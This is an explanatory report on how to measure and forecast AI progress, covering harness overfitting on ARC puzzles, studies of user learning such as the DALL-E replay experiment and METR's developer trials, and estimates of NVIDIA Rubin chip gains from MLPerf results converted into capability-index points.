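A first check is to run the system on new tasks of the same kind. Land tuned his system on the public puzzles and scored 3.2 points lower on the official test, which used puzzles he hadn't seen. That is slightly more than the 3 points that ARC Prize normally accepts on this test, so the harness may fit the public puzzles a little too closely. But the models also couldn't run and correct their programs during the official test, which may explain some of the drop. The system then scored 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which Land hadn't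 used in its design. Those tasks are also grid puzzles, so the score is only weak evidence of how the method would do on legal or medical questions.

Adding parts to the program that runs a model can even lower its score. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winning entry in a 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest scored best with all its extra components switched off. Its author had found that results on the public games poorly predicted the official ranking.

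Testing both models in both harnesses doesn't show whether a model has adapted to the benchmark. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training. Any advantage from this would appear in every harness, so the evaluator would count it as a gain in capability. To detect it, the evaluator needs tasks in a format the model hasn't seen.

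## Measuring what users add as they learn

Results can improve even when the model and the harness stay the same, because users learn what to ask for, which tasks to hand over and which answers to check. Evidence on the size of this gain comes from experiments on people and from records of people at work.

### The image-prompt experiment

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible with an AI image generator. They randomly assigned each person either DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model, or a version of its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. Everyone had up to 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. The generators kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants received $4, plus $8 if their best picture ranked in the top fifth.

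The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users on a scale where an identical picture scores 1, a small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24 percent longer prompts. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words in both groups' prompts, which suggests that the extra words added description rather than padding.

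Several weeks later, the researchers ran a replay test, in which they put the prompts from both groups through both models. The table shows the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

If the new model comes first, it adds 0.0084 with the old prompts, or 51 percent of the gain, and the new prompts add the other 49 percent. If the new prompts come first, they add only 0.0020, or 12 percent, and the model adds the other 88 percent. Chance could easily explain that 0.0020 difference. Averaging the two orders attributes 30 percent of the gain to users. The interaction makes up 37 percent of the gain, because the longer prompts were of little use until a model could follow them.

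The 49 percent estimate for users' share is also imprecise. The paper gives a p-value of 0.024 for the gain from new prompts on DALL-E 3, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. Users could therefore account for 6 to 90 percent of the total gain.

### How to read the half-and-half result

The 49 percent figure is relevant to an organisation that has the new model and wants to know what it would lose by keeping its old prompts. For an organisation that still has the old model, the relevant figure is 12 percent, and teaching staff to write longer prompts before the upgrade would probably achieve very little.

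Both figures come from one task and one pair of models, so they shouldn't be applied to AI progress in general. Each participant used only one model and spent less than half an hour on the task, so the experiment measured quick adjustment, which may differ from the effect of long practice. Weaker participants gained more from the new model itself, but the gain from adapted prompts didn't vary clearly with skill.

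Some participants used DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, in which the language model GPT-4 silently revised each prompt. Their lead over DALL-E 2 users was only 0.0069, so rewriting erased 58 percent of the gain, with an interval from 40 to 76 percent. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture or changed the meaning. It received only the text, and its usual purpose was to make pictures better, which can conflict with copying one exactly. The result shows that automation can do harm when it doesn't fit the user's goal, but not that software can never take over this kind of adaptation.

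For models from 2025 and 2026, much of the evidence on users comes from programming. Replay tests don't suit this work well, because a programmer's next message depends on the model's last reply. Researchers instead compare work with and without AI, or follow users over time.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long they would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

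The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Over 246 tasks, it increased their time by 19 percent, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

The raw averages show an even larger slowdown of 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. According to the developers' own forecasts, they would have taken 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The researchers corrected for this with the equation

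log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The slowdown of 19 percent corresponds to a value of 0.174 for b, since e^0.174 is 1.19.

Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects left AI little to add. The projects were also large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average, and had unwritten rules that the models lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

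The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is a serious problem for measuring learning by asking users, who may feel faster every month without getting faster. METR (2026), which also runs surveys on AI use, says people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately and calls surveys a "flawed but useful" complement to other evidence.

### Did the developers lack experience with AI?

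Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to fully explain the slowdown. Although 93 percent of the developers had used language models before, only 44 percent had used Cursor, and those who had used it slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI changed the result little, and the slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use.

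The data beyond 50 hours of Cursor use came from a single developer, who was about 25 percent faster with AI. This seemed to support the idea that the skill takes longer to build. After publication, however, a second developer, who was slower with AI, corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. Including both developers moves the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

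The trial is therefore decent evidence that the developers did not lack basic skills, which a few days of practice would fix. We can learn almost nothing from it about skills that take hundreds of hours to develop, because two people are too few to judge from and developers who benefit from a tool are also more likely to keep using it.

Even a speedup that grows with experience wouldn't necessarily show that people have learned to use AI better, because heavy users may get worse at working without it. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes with or without AI. A year later, it still takes 60 minutes with AI but 75 without. AI now appears to make the developer 1.25 times as fast, although the developer is no better at using it.

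### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

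METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

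A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 50 percent on the other four, or 26 percent overall. If the developer submitted only the first six, the measured saving would be 10 percent.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended tasks were also hard to describe in the form the trial required.

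*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for bias in the second trial's results, which raises the estimated speedup from about 6 percent overall to 20 percent. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so the 20 percent illustrates how large the bias could be and shouldn't replace the original estimate.

The two trials can't show how much of the returning developers' improvement came from learning. AI slowed the original group of 16 down by 19 percent and later sped up those who came back, but the second time they had better models and tools as well as more experience. Six of the original developers didn't return, and the pay had also changed.

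### Do long-standing users get better results?

Usage data cover far more people than any trial. In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. In one week of February 2026, the longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often.

Part of this gap is because the two groups brought different tasks. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow type of task, such as financial analysis of a specific company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the users might not always have agreed.

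All the conversations took place in the same week, so the gap can't come from models improving over time. It could still come from differences between people. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and Anthropic points out that its data leave out anyone who signed up a year earlier and then gave up.

Dropouts alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and half in 70 percent, so the average is 65 percent. Over six months, 40 people from the weaker half and 10 from the stronger half leave. The remaining 50 users average 68 percent, 3 points higher, although nobody has learned anything.

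Following the same people over time would solve this problem but create another, because the models would change while they learned. The difficulty comes from a simple identity:

length of use = current date − start date

Models improve over time, people who start at different times differ, and users learn more the longer they use a system. If an analyst compares users on the same date, those with more experience also started earlier, so they may be different kinds of people. If the analyst follows people who started on the same date, they gain experience as newer models arrive. A larger sample doesn't separate these effects, so the analyst needs other information, such as data on people who had access to the same models but didn't use them.

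### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, including some who never adopted the AI tools tracked in the company's usage logs. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product.

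Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything that changed at the company. Comparing adopters with other staff wouldn't isolate the effect of AI either, because early adopters were nearly two standard deviations more productive even before they adopted it.

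The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, which is about half of the total on a logarithmic scale. They split it with this equation:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + jump + slope × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

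A developer gains 12 percent as soon as they use AI, which is the jump of 0.11. The slope of 0.025 had added the remaining 0.27, or a factor of 1.31, by April 2026.

This second factor may not be learning, because accumulated lines are a poor measure of experience. In the equation, 0.17 of the 0.27 comes from the first thousand lines, which a coding agent can write within days. Productive developers also accumulate lines faster, so some of the effect may come from higher output leading to more use. Developers bought much more computing over the period, too. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Each pull request thus cost roughly 12 times as much in AI fees.

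Better models may explain another part. He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of three model releases. As a check, they also tested August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Their method therefore could not separate the effect of a better model from the general rise in AI use. The adjustment for each month removes changes that affect everyone equally, but a better model helps heavy users most, and heavy users have also accumulated the most lines.

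The timing of the gains supports the same conclusion. In a simpler version of the analysis, developers produced 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI, 1.55 times as many after six months and 1.99 times as many after nine. People usually gain the most early in learning, so the late jump suggests that something else changed. A developer who started in July 2025 reached the ninth month in April 2026, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

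The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt AI at different times estimate average gains of 14 and 18 percent, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods underestimate AI's effect when it grows with use.

### When people have a reason to raise the number

A target can change how people work without making them more skilled. Developers who know that their employer counts pull requests can split one piece of work into two pull requests, choose easier tasks or work longer hours. All of these raise the count, and after AI is introduced, the increase can look like learning.

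He and colleagues found little sign of this. Output barely changed on the date of the announcement and rose mainly when each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The timing is the strongest of these checks. The larger size is weaker evidence, because AI often writes more code than a person would for the same function. None of the checks measures whether the extra code was worth having.

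The effect also varied with the age of the code. AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, which covered mature projects. A developer who moves from old code to new could therefore appear to have become better at using AI.

### More code but few more releases

Coworkers still had to check the additional pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and automated tools took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure can miss defects that appear only after months.

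Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the same problem with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who may secretly use AI as well. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

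| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional code is useless without more human effort.

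A single stage with equal weights for code and review shows what 0.25 implies:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent, because review hasn't changed. The equal weights are invented, but output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1.

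A programmer can therefore keep getting better at using AI while the organisation gains almost nothing more. How much learning an evaluator finds depends largely on what they measure. The same data also suggest that demand for finished software can limit the gain. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

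The gains in their results also followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models played a role, since learning alone wouldn't explain that timing.

### The productivity J-curve

An organisation can remove such bottlenecks, but the work takes up time before it brings any benefit. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity falls at first, because staff spend time on training and new procedures, which don't count as output. It rises later if the investment succeeds.

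Suppose a team completes 100 jobs a week, then spends a tenth of its time for eight weeks rebuilding its review process. It completes 80 fewer jobs over that period. If it then completes 120 jobs a week, it makes up the loss in four weeks. An evaluator who stops measuring after eight weeks would record the 10 percent decline but miss the later gain.

He and colleagues compare their results with the introduction of computers between the 1970s and 1990s, when firms benefited only after a delay and a reorganisation of their work. Their own company shows a delay but no initial dip, since output rose as soon as developers adopted AI. METR's 19 percent slowdown could be the initial dip of a J-curve, with gains to follow, but it could equally mean that the tools didn't suit the work, so the slowdown alone isn't a reason to expect a later gain.

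### A trial that isolates learning

To isolate learning, a trial has to vary only how much people practise. For example, an evaluator might want to know how much three months of practice with a coding assistant improves people's performance.

The evaluator first chooses a model version that won't change during the trial. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own servers is the safest choice, because a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts. The evaluator also keeps the harness and the token limit for each task fixed. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake the effects of higher spending or the harness improvements described earlier for user learning.

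The evaluator then recruits newcomers and randomly selects half of them to use the assistant at work for three months while the others wait. Because the selection is random, the groups differ only by chance at the start, which a comparison of early and late adopters cannot guarantee. Experienced users take the same tests so that the evaluator can see how much the newcomers could still improve. But complete newcomers are becoming rare among programmers. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70 percent of developers reported using AI every day. The evaluator can instead recruit people who have used AI but are new to this particular assistant, although the trial then measures only what they still have to learn.

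Everyone takes one test at the start and another after three months, with different tasks of the same types. Half the participants get the two sets of tasks in reverse order, so an easier second set can't look like progress. Participants do some tasks without AI, to show whether their unaided skills have changed. The evaluator assigns the tasks, which prevents participants from holding some back. METR's options for future studies include fixed tasks, and shorter trials with higher pay to reduce refusals. Pay and bonuses stay the same throughout, and reviewers judge the work by a fixed standard without knowing which group each participant is in.

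If a new model comes out before the final test, the evaluator can include it by randomly assigning half of each group to the new model. The results then fill the familiar two-by-two table. In this invented example, the figures are average minutes per task:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting group | 85 | 68 |
| Practised group | 70 | 50 |

Practice makes users 1.21 times as fast with the old model (85 ÷ 70) and 1.36 times as fast with the new one (68 ÷ 50), so the skill carries over and helps slightly more after the upgrade. If the practised group had also taken 68 minutes with the new model, their practice would have given them no speed advantage after the upgrade.

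To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group. A difference of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and a difference of 0.19, the size of the total gain in the image experiment, requires about 430. Giving each person several tasks and a test at the start reduces these numbers. The evaluator should also keep testing people who stop using the assistant, because leaving them out would bring back the dropout problem in Anthropic's data.

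A trial of individuals can't show whether their employer benefits. To find out, the evaluator would have to assign whole teams, including their code reviewers, to practise or wait, and count finished releases. This is much more expensive, because the trial's precision depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people.

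## Forecasting the next jump from its separate parts

Gains from chips, software and skill arrive at different times and reach different people, so a forecast needs to specify one result, who will get it and when. For example, a cloud company can forecast how many tokens per second each of its Rubin chips will produce with DeepSeek-R1 in September 2027, but nobody can usefully forecast how much better AI in general will be next year.

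The forecaster then lists every source that could change this result, with the size of its gain, its delay, its limit and who gets it. The table uses earlier measurements and the estimates for Rubin worked out below:

| Source | Size of gain | Delay | Limit | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip | Rubin over GB300: 1.75–3.7x in inference, about 2x in training | None for inference once installed; about 10–19 months for a frontier model | Peak rate, bandwidth, links, power | Buyers |
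| Software stack | Typically 8% in six months; up to 2.75x on a new test | Weeks to a year | In training, 1 ÷ utilisation | Every owner who updates |
| More chips | 1.6x a year in leading systems | Construction time | Money and power | Companies that can pay |
| Software progress | About 10x a year (2–50x) | At least one training run | Unknown; may depend on compute | The developer, later its rivals |
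| Harness | From no clear effect to 36 points on one test | Days to months | What the model can do | Users of that harness |
| Practitioner learning | 3–4 points more successful conversations after six months, partly from differences between users | Months | Review and other human work | The team that learns |

Only some rows apply to each forecast. DeepSeek-R1 is a finished model, so a forecast of its speed leaves out software progress and the harness. A forecast of the best available model's test score needs nearly every row. However, a new chip adds training compute only once a laboratory has trained a model on it.

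Speed gains multiply, but multiplying all the low figures together and all the high figures together makes the range too wide, because independent gains rarely all fall at the same end of their ranges. For example, if new software will bring a gain of 1.2 to 2.4 times and a team's own tuning another 1.0 to 1.3 times, multiplying the extremes gives a range of 1.2 to 3.1 times. On a natural logarithmic scale, the two ranges extend 0.35 and 0.13 either side of their midpoints. The combined range extends √(0.35² + 0.13²) = 0.37 either side of its midpoint, which gives 1.3 to 2.8 times. If the same engineers write the software and do the tuning, the two gains may both be high or both be low, so the wider range is safer.

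### Rubin's first results

NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 72 chips per cabinet and a nominal 288 GB of memory per chip for Rubin, the same as for the GB300. Rubin's lead in speed must therefore come from faster arithmetic, memory or links, from better software, or from higher power consumption, rather than from linking more chips or having memory for more requests. According to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), NVIDIA credits part of the lead to updated arithmetic circuits and its four-bit format, NVFP4.

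Rubin made its debut in MLPerf Inference v6.1 in September 2026. NVIDIA entered it as a "preview", a label for systems that work but that customers can't yet generally buy. The table shows the speed per chip, in tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 and in queries per second for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text:

| Test | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 9,393 | 16,435 | 1.75 |
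| DeepSeek-R1, server | 7,042 | 16,332 | 2.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 3,612 | 9,066 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3-VL, offline | 18.1 | 33.2 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-VL, server | 16.8 | 32.3 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-VL, interactive | 4.8 | 18.2 | 3.74 |

NVIDIA's headline of "up to 3.7x" is the highest of these six ratios. Their geometric mean is 2.3.

Rubin's lead over the GB300 grows as the time limits tighten. With DeepSeek-R1, the offline test has no time limit, the server test allows 80 milliseconds per token and the interactive test allows 15. The GB300 runs a quarter slower in the server test than it does offline, while Rubin slows by less than 1 percent. The speedup to plan for is therefore about 1.75 times for a company that processes documents overnight and closer to 2.5 times for one that runs a chat service.

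Rubin's lead also depends on which GB300 entry it is compared with. The 7,042 figure comes from a 288-chip system, but Nebius had already reached 7,994 per chip on a single cabinet in April. Against the Nebius result, Rubin's lead in the server test falls from 2.3 times to 2.0 times.

Advertised gains per watt are far higher than any in the table. CoreWeave reports ten times as many tokens per megawatt as with Blackwell, and NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts the gain at up to 30 times for AI agents. According to Hardwareluxx, NVIDIA had earlier promised three times the performance per watt, and one of its executives later presented a 67-fold gain in throughput for agents. In MLPerf's interactive test with DeepSeek-R1, the gain per watt of chip power is only about 1.5 times. The larger figures probably compare the chips at speeds per user that the older one can barely sustain, as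 NVIDIA's earlier claims for the GB200 did.

### Counting each gain once

NVIDIA also says that new software made existing systems up to 1.6 times as fast between the April and September rounds. Rubin would be about 5.9 times as fast as a GB300 was in April (3.7 × 1.6) if both maximums came from the same test, but they may not have.

In the Qwen3-VL server test, the best result per chip rose 2.99-fold between the two rounds, according to an MLCommons figure cited by electrikman.ru. Rubin was 1.92 times as fast as the GB300 in September. If a GB300 also held the April record, software made it 1.56 times as fast between April and September (2.99 ÷ 1.92). The total gain is then 3.0, about half of 5.9.

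Multiplying Rubin's current speed by the 1.6 would also be wrong, because Rubin already ran with the September 2026 software. Only improvements made after that date can be added to a forecast.

The same approach divides a year of progress on DeepSeek-R1 between software and hardware. In the server test, the GB300 produced 2,907 tokens per second per chip in September 2025, and Rubin produced 16,332 a year later, 5.6 times as many. Software raised the GB300's speed 2.4-fold over the year, and Rubin added a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 51 percent of the gain and the new chip for 49 percent. Using Nebius' faster GB300 entry as the intermediate step raises software's share to 59 percent. These shares measure the software gain first, on the older chip. Measuring the hardware gain first would require running Rubin with software from 2025, which may not support the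 chip.

Forecasts of capability can also count a gain twice in less obvious ways. Epoch AI includes post-training in its best guess of tenfold software progress a year, so a forecaster who adds a separate gain for better reasoning training would count that training twice. Similarly, the best benchmark results already reflect months of expert tuning, so an operator who starts from one shouldn't add a further gain for learning to configure the chip.

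### Rubin in September 2027

CoreWeave says its GB200s improved substantially in the months after it installed them and expects the same from Rubin. The GB200 and GB300 give an idea of how large the gain could be. NVIDIA published results for both chips with DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025, and the September 2026 round gives their speed a year later:

| Tokens per second per chip | September 2025 | September 2026 | Gain |
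|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, offline | 4,024 | 7,261 | 1.80x |
| GB300, offline | 5,842 | 9,393 | 1.61x |
| GB200, server | 2,327 | 5,550 | 2.39x |
| GB300, server | 2,907 | 7,042 | 2.42x |

The systems grew from 72 to 288 chips over the year, but this probably matters little offline, since NVIDIA reports 99 percent scaling efficiency for its 288-chip GB300 entry.

These gains probably came largely from engineers learning to run a new kind of model, so they may not be typical of a chip's first year. DeepSeek-R1 was new to MLPerf in the September 2025 round, and the GB200, already the older chip by then, gained about as much as the GB300. Rubin's first results already benefit from what those engineers learned, so Rubin has less left to gain from better software on this model.

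More recent gains were much smaller. *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, NVIDIA's Chinese results page, lists offline results from April 2026. Comparing them with the September results gives twelve pairs for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-VL on four types of Blackwell chip. The median gain per chip was 8 percent in about half a year, and individual results ranged from a 3 percent loss to a 69 percent gain. Some pairs compare different companies or system sizes, which may explain the losses.

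In the low case, Rubin gains 8 percent every six months, or 17 percent in a year. In the high offline case, it repeats the GB300's 1.61-fold gain.

The server test needs a lower ceiling than the GB300's gain of 2.42 times would suggest. In September 2025, the GB300 reached only half of its offline speed in the server test, and a year later it reached three-quarters. Better scheduling had removed much of the loss. Rubin already runs at 99 percent of its offline speed, so it has almost no such loss left to remove. Its server speed can hardly exceed its offline speed, since the offline test is the same job without time limits. The high case is therefore 1.61 times for both tests:

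| Rubin with DeepSeek-R1 | September 2026 | Low case, September 2027 | High case, September 2027 | Compared with GB300 in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 16,400 | 19,200 | 26,400 | 2.0–2.8x |
| Server | 16,300 | 19,100 | 26,300 | 2.7–3.7x |

A repeat of the GB300's server gain would have put the upper end at 5.6 times.

These ratios compare next year's Rubin with this year's GB300. A company that already owns GB300s will also get software updates for them. If updates make both chips 17 percent faster offline, Rubin's lead stays at 1.75 times. If Rubin gains 61 percent and the GB300 only 17, the lead grows to 2.4 times. In the server test, the lead could shrink, because the GB300 runs a quarter slower there than it does offline and software could recover some of that speed.

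A new model could make the forecast too high or too low. DeepSeek-R1 will be more than two and a half years old in September 2027, and customers may want a model that nobody has tuned Rubin for yet. Early speeds would then be lower than in the table, and later gains would be larger.

### What the November training round adds

The next MLPerf round shows how much of Rubin's lead carries over to training. It didn't test inference, so it can't confirm the forecast for DeepSeek-R1. Hardwareluxx lists 16.12 minutes for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin chips. Google needed 31.96 minutes with 256 GB300s, which makes Rubin 2.0 times as fast. CoreWeave's own Rubin entry took 17.65 minutes, 1.8 times as fast as Google's. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* also reports NVIDIA's claim of up to twice the performance per chip.

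CoreWeave's comparison with the GB200 fits these figures. Its Rubin chips were 2.7 times as fast as its GB200s, which implies that the GB300 is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. NVIDIA had reported up to 1.6 times in the June round. Rubin's lead again varied with the job, and on the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, CoreWeave's Rubin chips were only 1.9 times as fast as its GB200s.

Four times as many Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 3.9 times as fast, and 1,024 chips finished in 4.14 minutes. CoreWeave entered its system in the category for hardware that customers can already buy or rent, two months after NVIDIA's preview.

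If a laboratory has no spare electricity, switching to Rubin would raise its training throughput by a factor of only 1.2, even though each chip is twice as fast. Rubin draws 1.64 times as much power, so the same supply of chip power would run 61 percent as many chips.

### From delivery to a frontier model

Customers get faster inference as soon as a cloud company installs new chips, but they wait much longer for a model trained on them. NVIDIA reported in July 2026 that Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, so July is a reasonable starting date.

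The GB200 is the closest precedent. It appeared in MLPerf results in spring 2025, yet Patel and Nishball wrote in August that nobody, not even the most advanced operators, had been able to complete a large-scale training run on it. The software was immature, and the copper links inside the cabinet still failed after extensive testing. Operators also complained that the tools for finding such faults were poor.

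These failures disrupt training more than inference. Thousands of chips train a model in sync, so one broken link can stop them all, while an inference service can send its requests to another cabinet. Patel and Nishball expected considerable improvement by the end of 2025. If they were right, about five to nine months passed between the first benchmarks and a cluster fit for a frontier training run.

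| Step | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a large cluster reliable | 5 months | 9 months |
| Main training run | 3 months | 6 months |
| Post-training and testing | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 10 months | 19 months |

The last two steps are assumptions because laboratories rarely publish such schedules. The estimate, counted from July 2026, is that the first frontier model trained mainly on Rubin would arrive between May 2027 and February 2028.

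Rubin could be ready sooner than the GB200 was, because operators now have experience with 72-chip cabinets. The November results also suggest this, but they come from runs of a few minutes on at most 1,024 chips, while a frontier run lasts for months on far more. The estimate may also be hard to check afterwards, since developers don't always name the chips behind a model. DeepSeek, for example, didn't name them for V4.

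New chips may contribute earlier through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Much of this work is generating text, so it resembles inference. A laboratory could move that part of its training to Rubin first and leave the long pre-training run on older chips. Rubin would then contribute to the resulting model, but its contribution would amount to less than a doubling of training compute.

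### Converting compute into capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which makes it a convenient unit for forecasts. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. To convert a chip's speed into points, a forecaster first expresses it as months of normal progress:

months of progress = 12 × log(one-off gain) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

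Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress is sixfold a year, the main estimate of Ho and colleagues. Effective compute then grows 30-fold a year. A chip that doubles training compute once adds 12 × log(2) ÷ log(30) = 2.4 months of progress, or about 3 points on the index.

The uncertainty about software progress affects the result more than the exact growth of compute does:

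| Growth of compute | Software progress | Value of one doubling | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 6x | 2.4 months | 3.1 |
| 4.2x | 2x | 3.9 months | 4.9 |
| 4.2x | 10x | 2.2 months | 2.8 |
| 4.2x | 50x | 1.6 months | 1.9 |

The conversion assumes that the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and that compute and software progress count equally. It also assumes that the laboratory uses the faster chips for a bigger training run, rather than to serve more customers or run more experiments. The largest training runs have used only a fraction of the largest systems, so chip speed often didn't limit them.

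Even then, the 3 points can't simply be added to the trend, because the trend already includes gains from new chips. Chips in leading systems became about 1.6 times as fast each year. Rubin arrived in MLPerf one year after the GB300 and trains twice as fast, which is 1.25 times the speed expected from the usual yearly improvement. By the formula, that extra speed is worth 0.8 months, or one index point.

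The same calculation with the GB200 gives a similar answer. The two chips' first training rounds were seventeen months apart. At the usual rate, performance would have risen by a factor of 1.9 in that time. CoreWeave measured a factor of 2.7, which is 1.4 times as large, a surplus of 1.4 points. A forecaster who adds 3 points to a trend of 15 points a year therefore counts most of Rubin's contribution twice.

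A laboratory still using H100s could see a larger jump. The GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B 4.2 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin is about twice as fast as the GB300 on another model. If the laboratory replaced its H100s with the same number of Rubins, it might get 8 times the compute, which would add more than 9 points to its score on the index. But it would mostly be catching up with competitors that had upgraded earlier, so the best score on the index might not rise.

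### The largest steps on the index

The two largest record-setting steps on the index since GPT-4 came with a new training method, reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview and o1, both released in late 2024. If new chips caused sudden jumps in capability, the largest steps should instead follow new generations of chips.

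The conversion helps to explain why a new chip would be unlikely to produce a step of that kind. A laboratory would need 5.5 times (√30) the training compute to match half a year of progress at once. The GB200 was 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in its first training round, and Rubin is about twice as fast as the GB300. By contrast, the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning training converts to 8 months of progress, or 10 points, but only for the kinds of task that benefited.

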